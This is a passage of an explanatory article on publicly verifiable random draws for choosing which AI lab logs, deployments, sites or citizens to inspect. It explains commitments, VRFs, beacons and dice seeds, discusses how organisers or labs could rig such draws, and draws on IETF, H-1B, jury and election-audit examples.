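# Publicly verifiable random selection for overseeing AI labs, and how collusion defeats it

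## What a verifiable draw is and what it could select in AI oversight

A verifiable draw is a random selection that people who took no part in it can check. Public bodies have long used random selection to choose jurors, tax returns to audit and ballots to recount. A body overseeing AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, would similarly have to choose which records of what ran on a lab's chips to read, which data centres to visit and, if it wanted ordinary citizens to judge a question, which citizens to seat, because it could not cover them all. Any computer can pick at random, but it is harder to show a sceptic afterwards that the pick was random.

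Suppose an inspector oversees eight data centres but has enough staff to visit only two. There are 28 possible pairs, and a fair draw gives each a 1 in 28 chance. If the draw names two sites belonging to the one company that has just criticised the inspector in public, the result may look rigged, but a fair draw could have produced it. A rigged draw could also produce a pair that looks balanced. Because the pair alone can't show whether the draw was fair, the evidence has to come from the procedure.

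Educated Guesswork's *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit*, a blog post prompted by US tax audits that looked suspiciously convenient, describes what a verifiable draw requires. To make the process transparent, it proposes publishing everything about the draw in advance except the random value.

### The five parts of a draw

The selection list contains every item or person that could be drawn, in a fixed order. Here it is the eight data centres, numbered 0 to 7. If the organiser publishes the names, anyone who knows of a ninth data centre can object. If the organiser masks the names for privacy or security, outsiders can still check that the list has not changed since publication, but they cannot easily tell whether it was complete.

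The selection rule is the published procedure that turns a random value into chosen entries. Outsiders can read it, test it on made-up values and confirm that it was published before the real value existed.

That random value is the seed, which determines the whole result. The seed is the hardest part to check, because a number looks the same whether a fair process or a cheat produced it. Educated Guesswork therefore requires a method for generating the seed that outsiders can verify, whose output nobody can predict in advance, and that no plausible group of cheats can control.

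The computation then applies the rule to the seed and involves no chance. *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, a page by the US standards agency NIST on public sources of random values, says that a random procedure the public can audit needs a well-specified deterministic operation, with randomness entering only as input. Anyone who has the list, the rule and the seed can rerun the computation on a laptop and must get the same two sites.

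The last part is acting on the result, and cryptography helps little with it. Educated Guesswork concedes that a tax agency can cheat by not auditing somebody the draw selected, and that catching this requires internal procedures, which the public cannot see.

### The tools

A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, and the same text always gives the same string. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a text from its hash except by guessing. An inspector who publishes the hash of the site list on Monday therefore cannot swap in another list on Friday. Guessing can work, though, when there are few possible texts. For example, there are only a billion possible US social security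 numbers. Educated Guesswork estimates that an attacker who knows a taxpayer's name and has a hash of the name and number together needs roughly 2<sup>30</sup> tries to find the number, which takes little computing power.

A *commitment* solves that problem. It is a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it, and the simplest way to make one is to add a long random number to the text before hashing. Two people can use a commitment to toss a coin by telephone. Ann writes "heads" followed by a 40-digit random number and reads out the hash. Ben learns nothing useful from the hash, and he guesses heads or tails. Ann then reveals the word and the number, and Ben recomputes the hash to confirm that she did not change her choice after hearing his guess.

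A *pseudorandom generator* stretches one seed into as many random-looking numbers as a draw needs. A toy version multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 8. From seed 6 it gives 1 and then 0, so the inspector visits sites 1 and 0; from seed 2 it gives 5 and then 4. This version has only eight seeds, so it can produce only eight of the 28 possible pairs, and an operator could work out which sites are never visited together. Real seeds are far longer, often 256 bits. *Randomness beacons in theory and practice* (Bonneau, 2025) gives a rule for lotteries that needs only a hash function: hash each entrant's name together with the seed, then sort the entrants by the result. The inspector would visit the first two sites on the sorted list.

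A *digital signature* shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it. The signer uses a private key, and everyone else checks the signature with the matching public key. If an operator signs a file stating that it runs eight sites and somebody changes the eight to a seven, the check fails. But an operator can also sign a false statement, so a valid signature does not show that the file is accurate.

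A *Merkle root* is a single hash that stands for a long list. Suppose the list has four logs, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each log, then hashes A's and B's hashes together, and C's and D's together. It hashes those two results into the root and publishes it. To prove later that C was on the list, the operator hands over C, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B, and the checker recomputes the root and compares it with the published one. With a million logs, the proof needs about 20 hashes, and the checker never sees the other logs.

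A *verifiable random function* (VRF) works like a hash function that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The holder can also supply a proof that lets anyone check the output against a public key. Each input has exactly one valid output, so a key holder who must use the input "draw 17" cannot try again for a better number. In the intuitive construction that Educated Guesswork describes, the key holder signs the input with a scheme that always gives the same signature for the same message. The hash of the signature is the output, and the signature is the proof.

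Finally, a *randomness beacon* is a service that publishes fresh random values on a fixed schedule. NIST's recipe for using one starts with a public statement *S*, which describes the operation and names a future time *t*. At time *t* the beacon emits a value *R*. The inspector then computes the seed

*Z* = Hash(*S* ‖ *R*),

where ‖ means joining two texts end to end, and does what *S* promised. Hashing the statement along with the beacon's value ties the seed to this one draw, so two agencies that rely on the same noon value still get unrelated seeds.

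### Bias, prediction and blocking

Bonneau describes an ideal beacon as one that attackers cannot manipulate, predict or block. These three attacks correspond to three ways a seed can be harmed.

Bias means steering the seed. Even partial bias can be worth paying for, because an operator gains from any drop in the odds that the inspector will visit a particular site. Prediction means knowing the seed early, which does not change those odds. An operator that learns on Wednesday which two of its eight sites Friday's draw will select has two days to tidy them up and can leave the other six as they are.

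Blocking means preventing the seed from appearing at all. Everybody notices a missing seed, but someone who can predict an unwelcome seed and block it may force a second draw and so bias the selection. In the example, each site has a 1 in 4 chance of a visit. If a site's operator can block one seed, the inspector visits that site only when both draws name it, and the chance falls to 1 in 16.

Bonneau also observes that attacks on randomness are invisible, whereas attacks on the consensus of a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together) are typically visible. Because a manipulated seed looks like any other, honest officials also benefit from a verifiable draw. NIST notes that public randomness stops auditors from biasing a selection "(or being accused of it)", and does the same for those under audit, who might otherwise be suspected of knowing the selection in advance.

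### What to draw, and why by chance

Compute logs are records of which jobs ran on which chips, when and for how long. Sampling them at random deters operators from falsifying them. If an inspector can examine one log in twenty and the operator knows which one, the operator can safely falsify the other nineteen. When the operator can't know, each falsified log carries a 1 in 20 risk of discovery, and the overall risk of being caught rises quickly with the number of logs falsified.

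For deployments (models in use by customers or by the lab's own staff) and physical sites, deterrence is still a reason to select at random, but protection against favouritism becomes the main one. AI labs compete with one another, and an inspector who picks targets at will can harass one and spare another. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, points out, for example, that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House task force that manages relations with AI companies while his agency investigates several of them. A random draw can still give a riskier site a higher chance of selection by giving it more entries on the selection list, provided that the organiser publishes the weights before the seed exists.

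Finally, a draw could select people for a public task, a practice long known as sortition. Proposals for a citizens' assembly on AI rely on it mainly for representation, because a panel that resembles the population can speak for it in a way that volunteers or appointees cannot. Austin complains that a handful of executives and officials now make high-stakes decisions about AI in private meetings, and says that governance must at minimum be "representative, transparent, and accountable". Choosing people by lot helps make governance representative, but it helps with transparency only if outsiders can check the draw.

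### Who might collude

Six parties can touch a draw, and one body may play several of the parts.

| Party | What it controls | Why it might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Operator: the AI lab or data centre under inspection | Its own records, and often the raw material for the selection list | To keep a log or site out of the draw, or to learn early that it is in |
| Inspector | The visit and the report on it | To target a disliked company or spare a friendly one |
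| Organiser of the draw | The timing, the rule and what the public sees | To please whoever appoints or pays it |
| Contributors to the seed | One share each of the random value | To sell that share, or the refusal to supply it |
| Beacon operators | The published values, which they may see first | To sell early knowledge or a steered value, perhaps for many draws at once |
| Chosen citizens | Their attendance and their votes | For money or favours from a company with an interest in the outcome |

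Acting alone, an operator that supplies the list of sites can leave one off, and an inspector can secretly skip a visit. Manipulating a random seed that many parties generated together requires collusion, and how many parties must collude depends on the design.

### Who can order an inspection of an AI lab

A draw is useful only to someone with the right to inspect what it selects. As of early December 2026, the European Union has the broadest such right in force. Since 2 August, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, obtain access to general-purpose AI models and require corrective measures. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026),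 in force since 10 August, allows access to include source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It also lets the Commission require a provider to switch off any logging that would trace the evaluators' work, so that the provider can't use it to learn what they examine.

Under the EU's AI Act, evaluations start for specific reasons rather than at random. *Article 92* allows the European Commission to start one when the information already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from a scientific panel. The implementing act provides for choosing outside experts through open calls, a standing list, direct appointment from that panel and ordinary procurement, but not by random selection.

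The United States has no federal statute of this kind. Roll Call (2026) reported in early June that President Trump had just signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier (most advanced) models. In September six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have now agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, with no deadline for finishing the audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had already told the Senate in a coalition letter that companies decide how far voluntary transparency goes, and asked for mandatory independent audits. However, "voluntary" may overstate the companies' freedom. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills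 yet*, say the administration's current approach in effect amounts to government approval before release.

Their article compares three proposals before Congress, none of which is law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Most of its measures, however, would start only after 18 months. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would instead rely on independent verification organisations. In the July version of FRONTIER, which has since been revised, a new Commerce Department official would license and oversee those organisations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

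Illinois has gone further than Congress. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, starting on 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, and that penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The auditors check each company against its own published safety framework, so a company that commits to less in its framework has an easier audit to pass.

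Illinois will require every covered developer to be audited every year, so no draw is needed to choose which lab to audit. A draw could instead select what to examine inside a lab, where an auditor or a resident evaluator has to choose among far more logs and deployments than anyone can read. It could also select the auditor. The Illinois law and the White House accord both leave the company to hire its own. NIST's list of uses for a beacon includes a close parallel, assigning judges to cases at random so that neither side can shop for a friendly one.

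## Fixing the list and the rule before the seed exists

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, chooses ten volunteers by lot each year to sit on its nominations committee. The committee nominates the IETF's leaders, so people care who is on it. For the first three years a member of the clergy drew slips of paper from a receptacle, and in the fourth year the chair's spouse drew them. The IETF switched to an algorithm in 1997. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004), known as RFC 3797, describes the version still in use. In February 2003 the body that coordinates internet names used an earlier version to pick the prefix for domain names in non-Latin scripts, so that nobody could stake a claim before the choice was public.

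### The IETF's procedure

The chair first publishes a numbered list of eligible volunteers, early enough for anyone to dispute it. In 2026, volunteering closed on 30 June. The IETF's timetable set the first list for 1 July and the final list for 8 July, leaving a week for disputes.

The chair also names the exact rule and the sources of randomness before they produce any results. The IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026) named four lotteries: US Powerball on 8 July, EuroMillions and a Western Australian lottery on 10 July, and New Zealand's Lotto on 11 July. It was sent about nine hours before the Powerball draw.

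Eastlake prefers lotteries because governments take care to run them on time, and because anyone who rigged one would almost certainly be after the prize money. Some earlier draws relied on share prices and trading volumes, which also look unpredictable, but suspended trading, mergers and share splits made it unclear which number counted. Somebody then has to choose the number, and by that time the choice may determine who sits on the committee.

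Eastlake thinks three or four sources are enough, since each extra one might be late or cancelled. The last source to report should supply much of the randomness. Suppose instead that three lotteries have already reported and the last source is the number of people at a meeting. Someone who can bring in a few extra people can work out which committee each attendance figure would produce and aim for the one they prefer. Eastlake rules out attendance figures altogether because the IETF could influence them.

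Once the numbers are out, everyone who wants to check the draw writes them down in the same way: in ascending order within each source, with a full stop after each number and a slash after each source. Eastlake's worked example, with 25 volunteers and made-up results, gives the text

9319./2.5.8.10.12./9.18.26.34.41.45./

The format has to be this exact because some newspapers report lottery numbers in the order of the draw and others in numerical order, and a single misplaced digit changes the hash completely. For each pick, the rule adds a counter to both ends of the text and hashes the result to get a very large number. Dividing the first number by 25 leaves a remainder of 16, and the rule adds one, so volunteer 17 is the first member. That volunteer leaves the list, and the remainder from dividing the second number by 24 is used to pick the next member from the rest.

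The chair publishes the inputs and the result, and people have about a week to repeat the calculation and object. Mishra reports in *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* that nobody objected in 2026.

### A draw from ten entries

A smaller version can be worked out by hand. An inspector wants to examine three of a lab's ten deployments, which the published list names A to J, in order. The seed is a two-digit lottery number. The rule adds 1 to the seed for the first pick, 2 for the second, and so on. It cubes the sum and keeps the remainder after division by 101. It then divides that remainder by the number of entries left, and the new remainder plus one is the position of the pick among them. The lottery then produces 46.

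| Pick | Value | Entries left | Remainder | Position | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47³ gives 96 | 10 | 6 | 7 | G |
| 2 | 48³ gives 98 | 9 | 8 | 9 | J |
| 3 | 49³ gives 85 | 8 | 5 | 6 | F |

The inspector examines G, J and F. This toy seed is too short, because there are 120 ways to choose three entries from ten and only 100 two-digit numbers. Each bit in a seed doubles the number of possible seeds, and this draw needs 6.9 bits while a two-digit seed supplies 6.6. Choosing ten people from 100 takes 44 bits, although Eastlake considers 40 close enough in practice. One Powerball draw supplies about 30 bits, so the IETF needs more than one lottery.

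Suppose J turns out to have shut down last month. Eastlake's remedy is to skip J and run the rule once more. The fourth value is 63, which leaves no remainder when divided by seven, the number of entries still on the list, so A replaces J, while G and F stay.

Deleting an entry would be much worse. If the organiser notices that D should never have been on the list, removes it and reruns the draw with nine entries, seed 46 selects H, C and B. All three results change, even though the original draw had not picked D. Eastlake therefore keeps doubtful names on the list, freezes its numbering on publication and rejects late claims from people who are missing from it, so that each doubtful name affects at most one pick. He objects to changing a published list even before the seed is known, because it "just smells bad".

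The skipping rule also enforces the limit of two committee members per employer. The IETF's *Nomcom 2020-2021* (2020) records that the chair skipped the tenth name because Cisco already had two members.

### What a late change makes possible

Suppose the organiser wants to spare G and can still change something after the lottery has produced 46. The organiser could swap G and A on the list, or delete D. Starting the counter at 0 instead of 1 would be less conspicuous, because it would look like an ordinary programming slip, and it would select D, H and C. The organiser could also find something wrong with the lottery and name another one.

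All of these are forms of grinding, which means trying many permitted inputs in private and submitting the one that gives the best result. If each new attempt is effectively random, one retry has a 70 percent chance of sparing G, and two retries raise that to 91 percent. Targeting G takes more attempts because only three draws in ten select it, but an organiser with ten variants has a 97 percent chance that at least one selects G.

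Correcting real errors is also dangerous at this stage. Educated Guesswork points out that someone who has spotted an error can wait for the result and report the error only if they dislike the result.

The IETF had to correct a draw in August 2022. The chair, Rich Salz, had already written to the new members when other people tried to repeat the calculation. "It appears that nobody can repeat my results," Salz wrote in the IETF's *NomCom selection is wrong* (2022). Six hours later, the IETF's *Corrected announcement of NomCom members* (2022) explained that Salz had run the rule on a different list from the one posted in July. Salz could not influence the result by running the rule again, because the posted list and the lottery numbers allowed only one answer, which several people had checked. Without a list fixed in advance, outsiders could have seen that the two results differed but not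 which of them was right.

Replacements are harder to protect from manipulation. *Next steps after objection resolution* (Salz, 2022) describes going down the list to fill a seat after one of that year's ten members stopped answering messages. The 11th and 13th names declined, the 12th would have been Huawei's third member, and the 14th accepted. By then anyone could compute the whole order, so a member who declines can know who is next, and a company that wants that person on the committee could pay the member to step aside.

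A revision draft of *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2024) proposes a fix. If the chair disqualifies somebody under the rules, the next name still moves up, but if somebody declines or can't be reached, the chair holds a small new draw. Before naming the lotteries, the chair picks a secret number, hashes it, hashes the result, and so on for, say, 20 rounds, then publishes only the last hash. For the first new draw, the chair discloses the 19th hash. Anyone can hash it once to check that it produces the published one, and the rule combines it with the lottery numbers. A second new draw uses the 18th hash, and so on. The chair can't steer these draws because the secret was fixed before the lottery numbers existed.

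But once the lottery numbers are out, the chair alone can calculate who would replace a member who declines, so a chair and a member acting together could still trade the seat. The draft also replaces MD5, an ageing hash function, with one based on SHA-256. The 2023 chair used the new draws for replacements, but the draft expired in December 2024, and the IETF was still citing RFC 3797 in 2026.

An inspector of AI labs would face the same problem if a lab could declare a selected site unavailable, perhaps for maintenance. A lab that owns both the selected site and the next one in the order could then choose which of them the inspector sees.

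### Lists that outsiders may not read

The IETF can publish its list because everyone on it volunteered, but a tax agency can't publish the names of everyone it might audit. An AI lab would object to publishing its unreleased models, its customers' deployments and the addresses of its data centres. Some of those objections would be reasonable, because thieves and foreign intelligence services could read the list. Educated Guesswork describes several ways for a tax agency to publish a masked list.

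Hashing each name together with its social security number doesn't hide the list from a determined attacker, who could hash every possible name and number pair in the country in fewer than 2<sup>60</sup> steps. The attacker has to do this only once to guess the whole list. Sorting the hashes numerically at least removes the clues that alphabetical order would give. A lab's list would be easier to guess if each entry were just a product name and version number.

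Committing to each entry with its own secret random number (the salt) stops the guessing but lets the agency cheat in another way. If it wants to audit Alice Atlanta, it can fill most of the list with commitments to her, each with a different salt so that they look unrelated. When the draw selects one of them, the agency opens it for Alice. She can confirm that the entry is hers and that the draw picked it, but she can't see that most of the other entries are hers too.

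A VRF prevents this because it allows only one valid output for each identity. The agency publishes the sorted outputs, and anyone it audits receives a proof that one of the outputs is theirs. If Alice's output appeared twice, everyone would see two identical entries.

The agency can still leave a friend off the list. Educated Guesswork identifies no simple remedy, because checking for omissions would require a list of valid identities, which the masking was supposed to keep private. Letting taxpayers ask for proof that they are on the list would not help much, since the friend has no reason to ask.

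| Form of the list | Can outsiders identify entries? | Can the list's author hide duplicates? | Can the author hide an omission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open names | Yes | No | Not from people who know the missing item |
| Plain hashes | Yes, by guessing | No, equal entries have equal hashes | Not from people who can guess the missing item |
| Salted commitments | No | Yes | Yes |
| VRF outputs | No | No, if each item has one fixed name | Yes |

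The incentives change when a lab writes the list. A tax agency might add entries to target someone, while a lab would add them to make its risky deployments less likely to be selected. Suppose a lab has 1,000 deployments and the inspector examines 20, so each has a 2 percent chance of selection. Adding 1,000 invented deployments would halve that chance, but the lab would have to explain every invented entry the inspector drew. The chance that the inspector would draw none is less than one in a million.

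Duplicates are safer for the lab because every entry corresponds to a real deployment. Under salted commitments, the lab could enter each of its 500 most harmless deployments three times, which also brings the list to 2,000 entries. The chance that the inspector's 20 picks include the same deployment twice is only about 13 percent.

A VRF would stop this only if each deployment had one fixed name. The tax agency can't change a taxpayer's social security number at will, but a lab names its own deployments, and the VRF gives different outputs for "assistant 12" and "assistant-12". The selection rule therefore has to specify how to name an entry, for instance by combining a hash of the model file with the address of the service that runs it.

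### Giving risky entries more weight in secret

Extra entries can also be a legitimate way to give riskier items more weight, but if the weights are public, everyone learns which sites the inspector worries about most. An alternative is to put the risky items on a separate list and sample it more heavily. This hides their names but reveals how many there are, and it becomes clumsy with more than a few levels of risk.

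Educated Guesswork instead numbers the copies. A taxpayer who should have twice the usual chance appears as "Alice Atlanta: 1" and "Alice Atlanta: 2". The VRF turns these into two unrelated outputs, so outsiders can't tell they belong together. If the agency improperly added "Alice Atlanta: 3" and the draw selected it, Alice could object, because she knows people in her income bracket get only two entries.

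Suppose six of a lab's ten deployments get one entry each, three get two, and the riskiest gets four. Outsiders see 16 meaningless strings. If the inspector draws two of them, the riskiest deployment has a 45 percent chance of selection, and a deployment with a single entry has a 12.5 percent chance. In 5 percent of draws, both picks belong to the riskiest deployment. The inspector could then do one fewer inspection, or could prove that a further pick is justified without naming the deployment. To allow that proof, each published entry is a hash of the deployment's VRF output and a copy number. If both picks belong to the same deployment, the inspector discloses its VRF output, and anyone can confirm that it produces both entries.

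This disclosure reveals the weight of that one deployment, a side effect that Educated Guesswork does not mention. Anyone with the VRF output can hash it with the numbers 3, 4 and 5 and see which results are on the list.

The design is also harder to apply to AI labs. Alice knows her own income, but a lab may not know how risky the inspector considers a deployment, so it can't tell whether a fourth copy is legitimate. The inspector could publish a commitment to the whole table of weights along with the list. A court or a second agency could open the table later, and a lab that lost the draw could demand to see its own line. That would show the inspector had not changed the weights after the draw, but somebody would still have to judge whether they were reasonable.

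### Too many entries: the H-1B lottery

The United States runs a large weighted draw with public weights. Employers who want to hire skilled foreign workers on H-1B visas register them with the immigration agency USCIS, which draws lots because demand exceeds an annual cap. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that in the draw for fiscal year 2027, the first to use weights, each registration received one to four entries depending on the job's wage level. No registration could win more than once.

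Those extra entries were official, but a few years earlier employers had found a way to create their own. The draw at the time selected registrations rather than people, so several companies could register the same worker. If a quarter of registrations win, a worker with one registration has a 25 percent chance and a worker with three has 58 percent. The law firm Adams and Reese says registrations peaked at more than 780,000, largely because of growth in the technology industry and these multiple registrations.

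A perfect seed would not have solved the problem, because every registration already had an equal chance. USCIS solved it by counting each worker, identified by passport, as one entry, so a second employer's registration no longer improved the worker's odds. USCIS's *FY 2027 H-1B Cap Initial Registration Period Opens on March 4* refers to selecting registrations for "unique beneficiaries".

It is hard to say how much that change achieved by itself, since the registration fee also rose from $10 to $215. Wolfsdorf Rosenthal's *H-1B Cap Reached* reports that valid registrations fell again for fiscal 2027, from 343,981 to 211,600, but that drop can't be attributed to the passport rule because it coincided with new weights that made low-wage registrations less likely to succeed and a new $100,000 fee on some petitions.

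### Too few entries: the Hartford jury list

The federal court in Hartford, Connecticut, had the opposite problem. In 1989 its clerk collected voter lists from 84 towns, and a computer centre at Yale University combined about a tenth of the names into a master list of roughly 68,000. Over the next three years the centre's computer drew 4,631 names at random for jury questionnaires. None of the people drawn lived in Hartford or New Britain, the two largest cities in the area.

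In *United States v. Osorio*, a ruling on a defendant's challenge to the grand jury, Daly (1992) found that 63 percent of the area's voting-age black residents and 68 percent of its voting-age Hispanic residents lived in the two cities. Hispanics made up 5.07 percent of the voting-age population but only 0.77 percent of the people who had qualified for jury service. Black residents made up 6.34 percent of the voting-age population and 3.08 percent of those who had qualified.

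The causes were different for the two cities. New Britain's names never entered the computer. The clerk had received the paper list and passed it on, but Yale no longer had it. About 5,500 Hartford names were in the computer, and the man who ran the draws testified that chance alone had kept them from being picked. A single pick would miss Hartford about 92 times in 100, but the probability of missing it 4,631 times in a row was less than one in 10<sup>174</sup>. Judge Daly called the testimony "untenable" and dismissed the indictment.

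Time magazine later reported that the last letter of "Hartford" had slipped into a column that held information about the jurors, and the computer read the "d" as meaning they were dead. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit noted in *U.S. v. Jackman* (1995) that nobody had explained what happened to New Britain's list.

That case arose because the repair also failed. The court's staff added both cities to the master list and drew 1,000 new names. But when a trial needed jurors, the jury clerk first used up the names already in the clerk's own computer, all of which came from the old draws. For Gary Jackman's trial, the clerk called 78 people from the old names and only 22 from the new ones. The appeals court overturned his conviction. An inspector who corrects a faulty list would similarly have to discard any unused picks from the old one.

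Publishing the number of names from each town would have exposed the New Britain gap immediately. To find the Hartford error, outsiders would have had to rerun the selection, because the names were on the list but the program skipped them. Instead, a defence lawyer and a statistician discovered the problem from the results, which was possible only because the omission was so large and the draws so numerous. If a lab leaves 5 percent of its deployments off the list and the inspector draws 20, a draw from the complete list would still include none of the missing ones 36 percent of the time. The inspector also wouldn't know which deployments to look for.

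### Who could vouch for an AI lab's list

A complete list of a lab's deployments contains each one exactly once, so the list needs a definition of a deployment. If the lab can enter "internal research" as a single deployment, it can put its riskiest model there among hundreds of routine uses. If it can count every customer separately, it can pad the list with thousands of accurate but harmless entries. Training runs are just as hard to count, because engineers stop them, restart them from saved copies and split them into branches. The inspector, rather than the lab, should therefore write the definition and publish it with the selection rule.

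Examining the selected entries can show that they are real, but not that the list is complete. Financial auditors look for missing entries by taking a document from outside the accounts, such as a delivery note, and checking whether the accounts contain a matching record. An inspector could pick 50 invoices for computing time at random and ask the lab which listed run each one paid for. If 5 percent of the invoices had paid for unlisted runs, there would be about an 8 percent chance that the sample included none of them. The lab might attribute a secret run's invoice to a listed run, so the inspector would also have to compare dates and add up the chip-hours, perhaps against records of data-centre traffic that the operator had committed to at the time.

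A cross-check of this sort found names missing from the IETF's list in 2022. People could volunteer by ticking a box when they registered for a meeting, but staff had passed on those names more than two weeks before the final list came out, as Salz (2022) explains in *Registration/volunteer gap*. When somebody raised the problem, Salz compared the registrations with the list and found about seven qualified people missing. The draw had been from 267 names. Had the seven been included, there was roughly a 23 percent chance that at least one of them would have won a seat. The seed was public by then, and Salz let the result stand and promised a fix for the following year.

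For an AI lab, the outside records would have to come from people who can see its work but don't depend on it. Customers know which deployments they use, but they can't see models that only the lab's staff use. Cloud companies know how many chips a lab rented and for how long, but not necessarily what ran on them. They may also have reasons to stay quiet. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic and rent computing to it, and Google trains its own models in its own data centres. A chip supplier or an electricity company could confirm the size of a site, but not how many runs took place there.

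The lab's employees know most about what is missing from the list. The lab could let them read the unmasked version before the seed exists, and each team could check that its own runs and deployments were included, as IETF volunteers check for their names. The inspector would need to offer a confidential way to report gaps, and the law would have to protect those who used it. To hide a training run, the lab would then need everyone who worked on it to stay silent and a supplier whose invoices matched the false list.

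## Drawing the seed by hand: dice, balls and lottery machines

Once the list and the rule are fixed, American election officials often make the seed with dice. Radcliffe (2026), in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, reports that Texas rolled 20 ten-sided dice in November to begin its first statewide risk-limiting audit. In such an audit, people read a random sample of paper ballots by hand. If the sample leaves too much doubt about who won, they read more, and may eventually count every ballot.

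### A public dice roll, step by step

Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), each county with suitable machines commits to two files by uploading them with their hashes no later than 2 p.m. on the tenth day after the election. One is the ballot manifest, which lists every batch of ballots, how many ballots it contains and which box holds it. The other records how the machines read each ballot.

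On the thirteenth day, Colorado holds a public meeting, which it must announce at least a week ahead. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2025) invited people to an office in Denver or a Zoom call. Officials randomly pick members of the public from the attendees to take turns rolling a ten-sided die. Each roll supplies the next digit of the seed, which must have at least 20 digits. If nobody attends, staff roll instead. WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reports that randomly picked state employees rolled the dice in Georgia, which may do less to reassure someone who distrusts the state.

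Colorado publishes the seed immediately and must name the selected ballots before midnight. A program expands the seed into positions in the manifest, much as the IETF's rule does with its lottery numbers. In a training example from the Texas Secretary of State, a manifest covers 6,625 ballots and the program returns 538 and then 763. Officials look up which batch contains ballot 538 and fetch that ballot. In Colorado, two people from different parties fetch each ballot or watch staff do it, and check the seal on the box against the log.

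Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* gives the California county's seed, 92657835917072365834, and points observers to a separate program that should produce the same sample, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The *California Code of Regulations* also lets officials use a spreadsheet function that shows a new random number whenever they refresh it. An official who disliked a number could refresh again, and the spreadsheet would keep no record of the first one.

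### Why officials roll 20 times rather than thousands

Arel Cordero, David Wagner and David Dill argued for using dice in *The Role of Dice in Election Audits* (2006). *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, by Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, describes a simplified version of the 2006 method, which needs no seed. To choose among 5,000 precincts, officials roll four dice of different colours, one for each digit. A roll of 4, 0, 5 and 2 selects precinct 4,052. If the number is too high or has already come up, they roll again.

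Rolling dice works well for small samples. But some audits select each precinct with a probability that depends on its size, which requires a separate random number for each precinct. Rivest (2008), in *A “Sum of Square Roots” (SSR) Pseudorandom Sampling Method For Election Audits*, calculates that six rolls for each of 5,000 precincts would take over 83 hours. If precincts did their own rolling to save time, local officials might keep rolling until they got a result that let them avoid an audit. Rivest instead proposes rolling 15 digits centrally and expanding them into a number for each precinct, using a formula that works on a $3 calculator.

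Boulder County (2008) used this formula in a real audit, with the seed 702758241994347. To get the random number for batch 000149, an observer splits the seed into three blocks of five digits and puts two digits of the batch number in front of each. The observer then adds the square roots:

√0070275 + √0182419 + √4994347 = 265.094 + 427.105 + 2234.804 = 2927.003

The part after the decimal point, 0.003267 to six places, is the batch's random number. A low number makes selection more likely, and this batch went to the top of its race's list.

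A seed also has to be long enough, because short seeds help an attacker, as Rescorla (2009) warns in *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness*. With a four-digit seed, a cheat could compute all 10,000 possible samples before the election and tamper with the precincts that appear least often. With 20 digits, the same search would take more than 3,000 years at a billion seeds per second.

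### Loaded dice

Witnesses who watch a dice roll may not be able to tell whether it is fair. Calandrino and colleagues point out that an official could swap in a weighted die or put a little glue on one face, and that the first person to examine the dice could be the one who tampers with them.

When dice select precincts directly, one bad die can leave some precincts with no chance of selection. Suppose a die never shows a number below five. A cheat can then safely tamper with precincts such as 1,420 and 4,444, whose digits are all below five, without knowing which digit that die will supply. If the same die supplies one digit of a 20-digit seed, it only halves the number of possible seeds, and the hash spreads the selections from the remaining seeds across the whole list.

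Calandrino and colleagues go further and propose that people with opposing interests each roll 50 digits privately at home, using their own dice if they like, and seal them in a signed envelope. Officials then open the envelopes in front of observers and hash all the digits into one seed. If just one participant rolls honestly and keeps the result secret, nobody can predict or steer the sample.

Boulder did something similar, but each of its five participants rolled only three digits. If four of them had conspired, the fifth person's digits would have allowed only 1,000 possible seeds. The four could have searched for a set of twelve digits with which few of the fifth person's possible rolls would select a favoured batch. Trying a million sets would cut a 5 percent chance of selection to about 2 percent.

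### Three draws that failed

On 1 December 1969 the United States drew birthdays to decide the order in which it would conscript young men. Staff had put 366 dates into capsules and loaded them into a box one month at a time, mixing each new month into those already there. January's capsules were therefore mixed eleven times and December's only once. They then poured the capsules into a deep bowl, and people drew mostly from the top, where many of the later dates lay.

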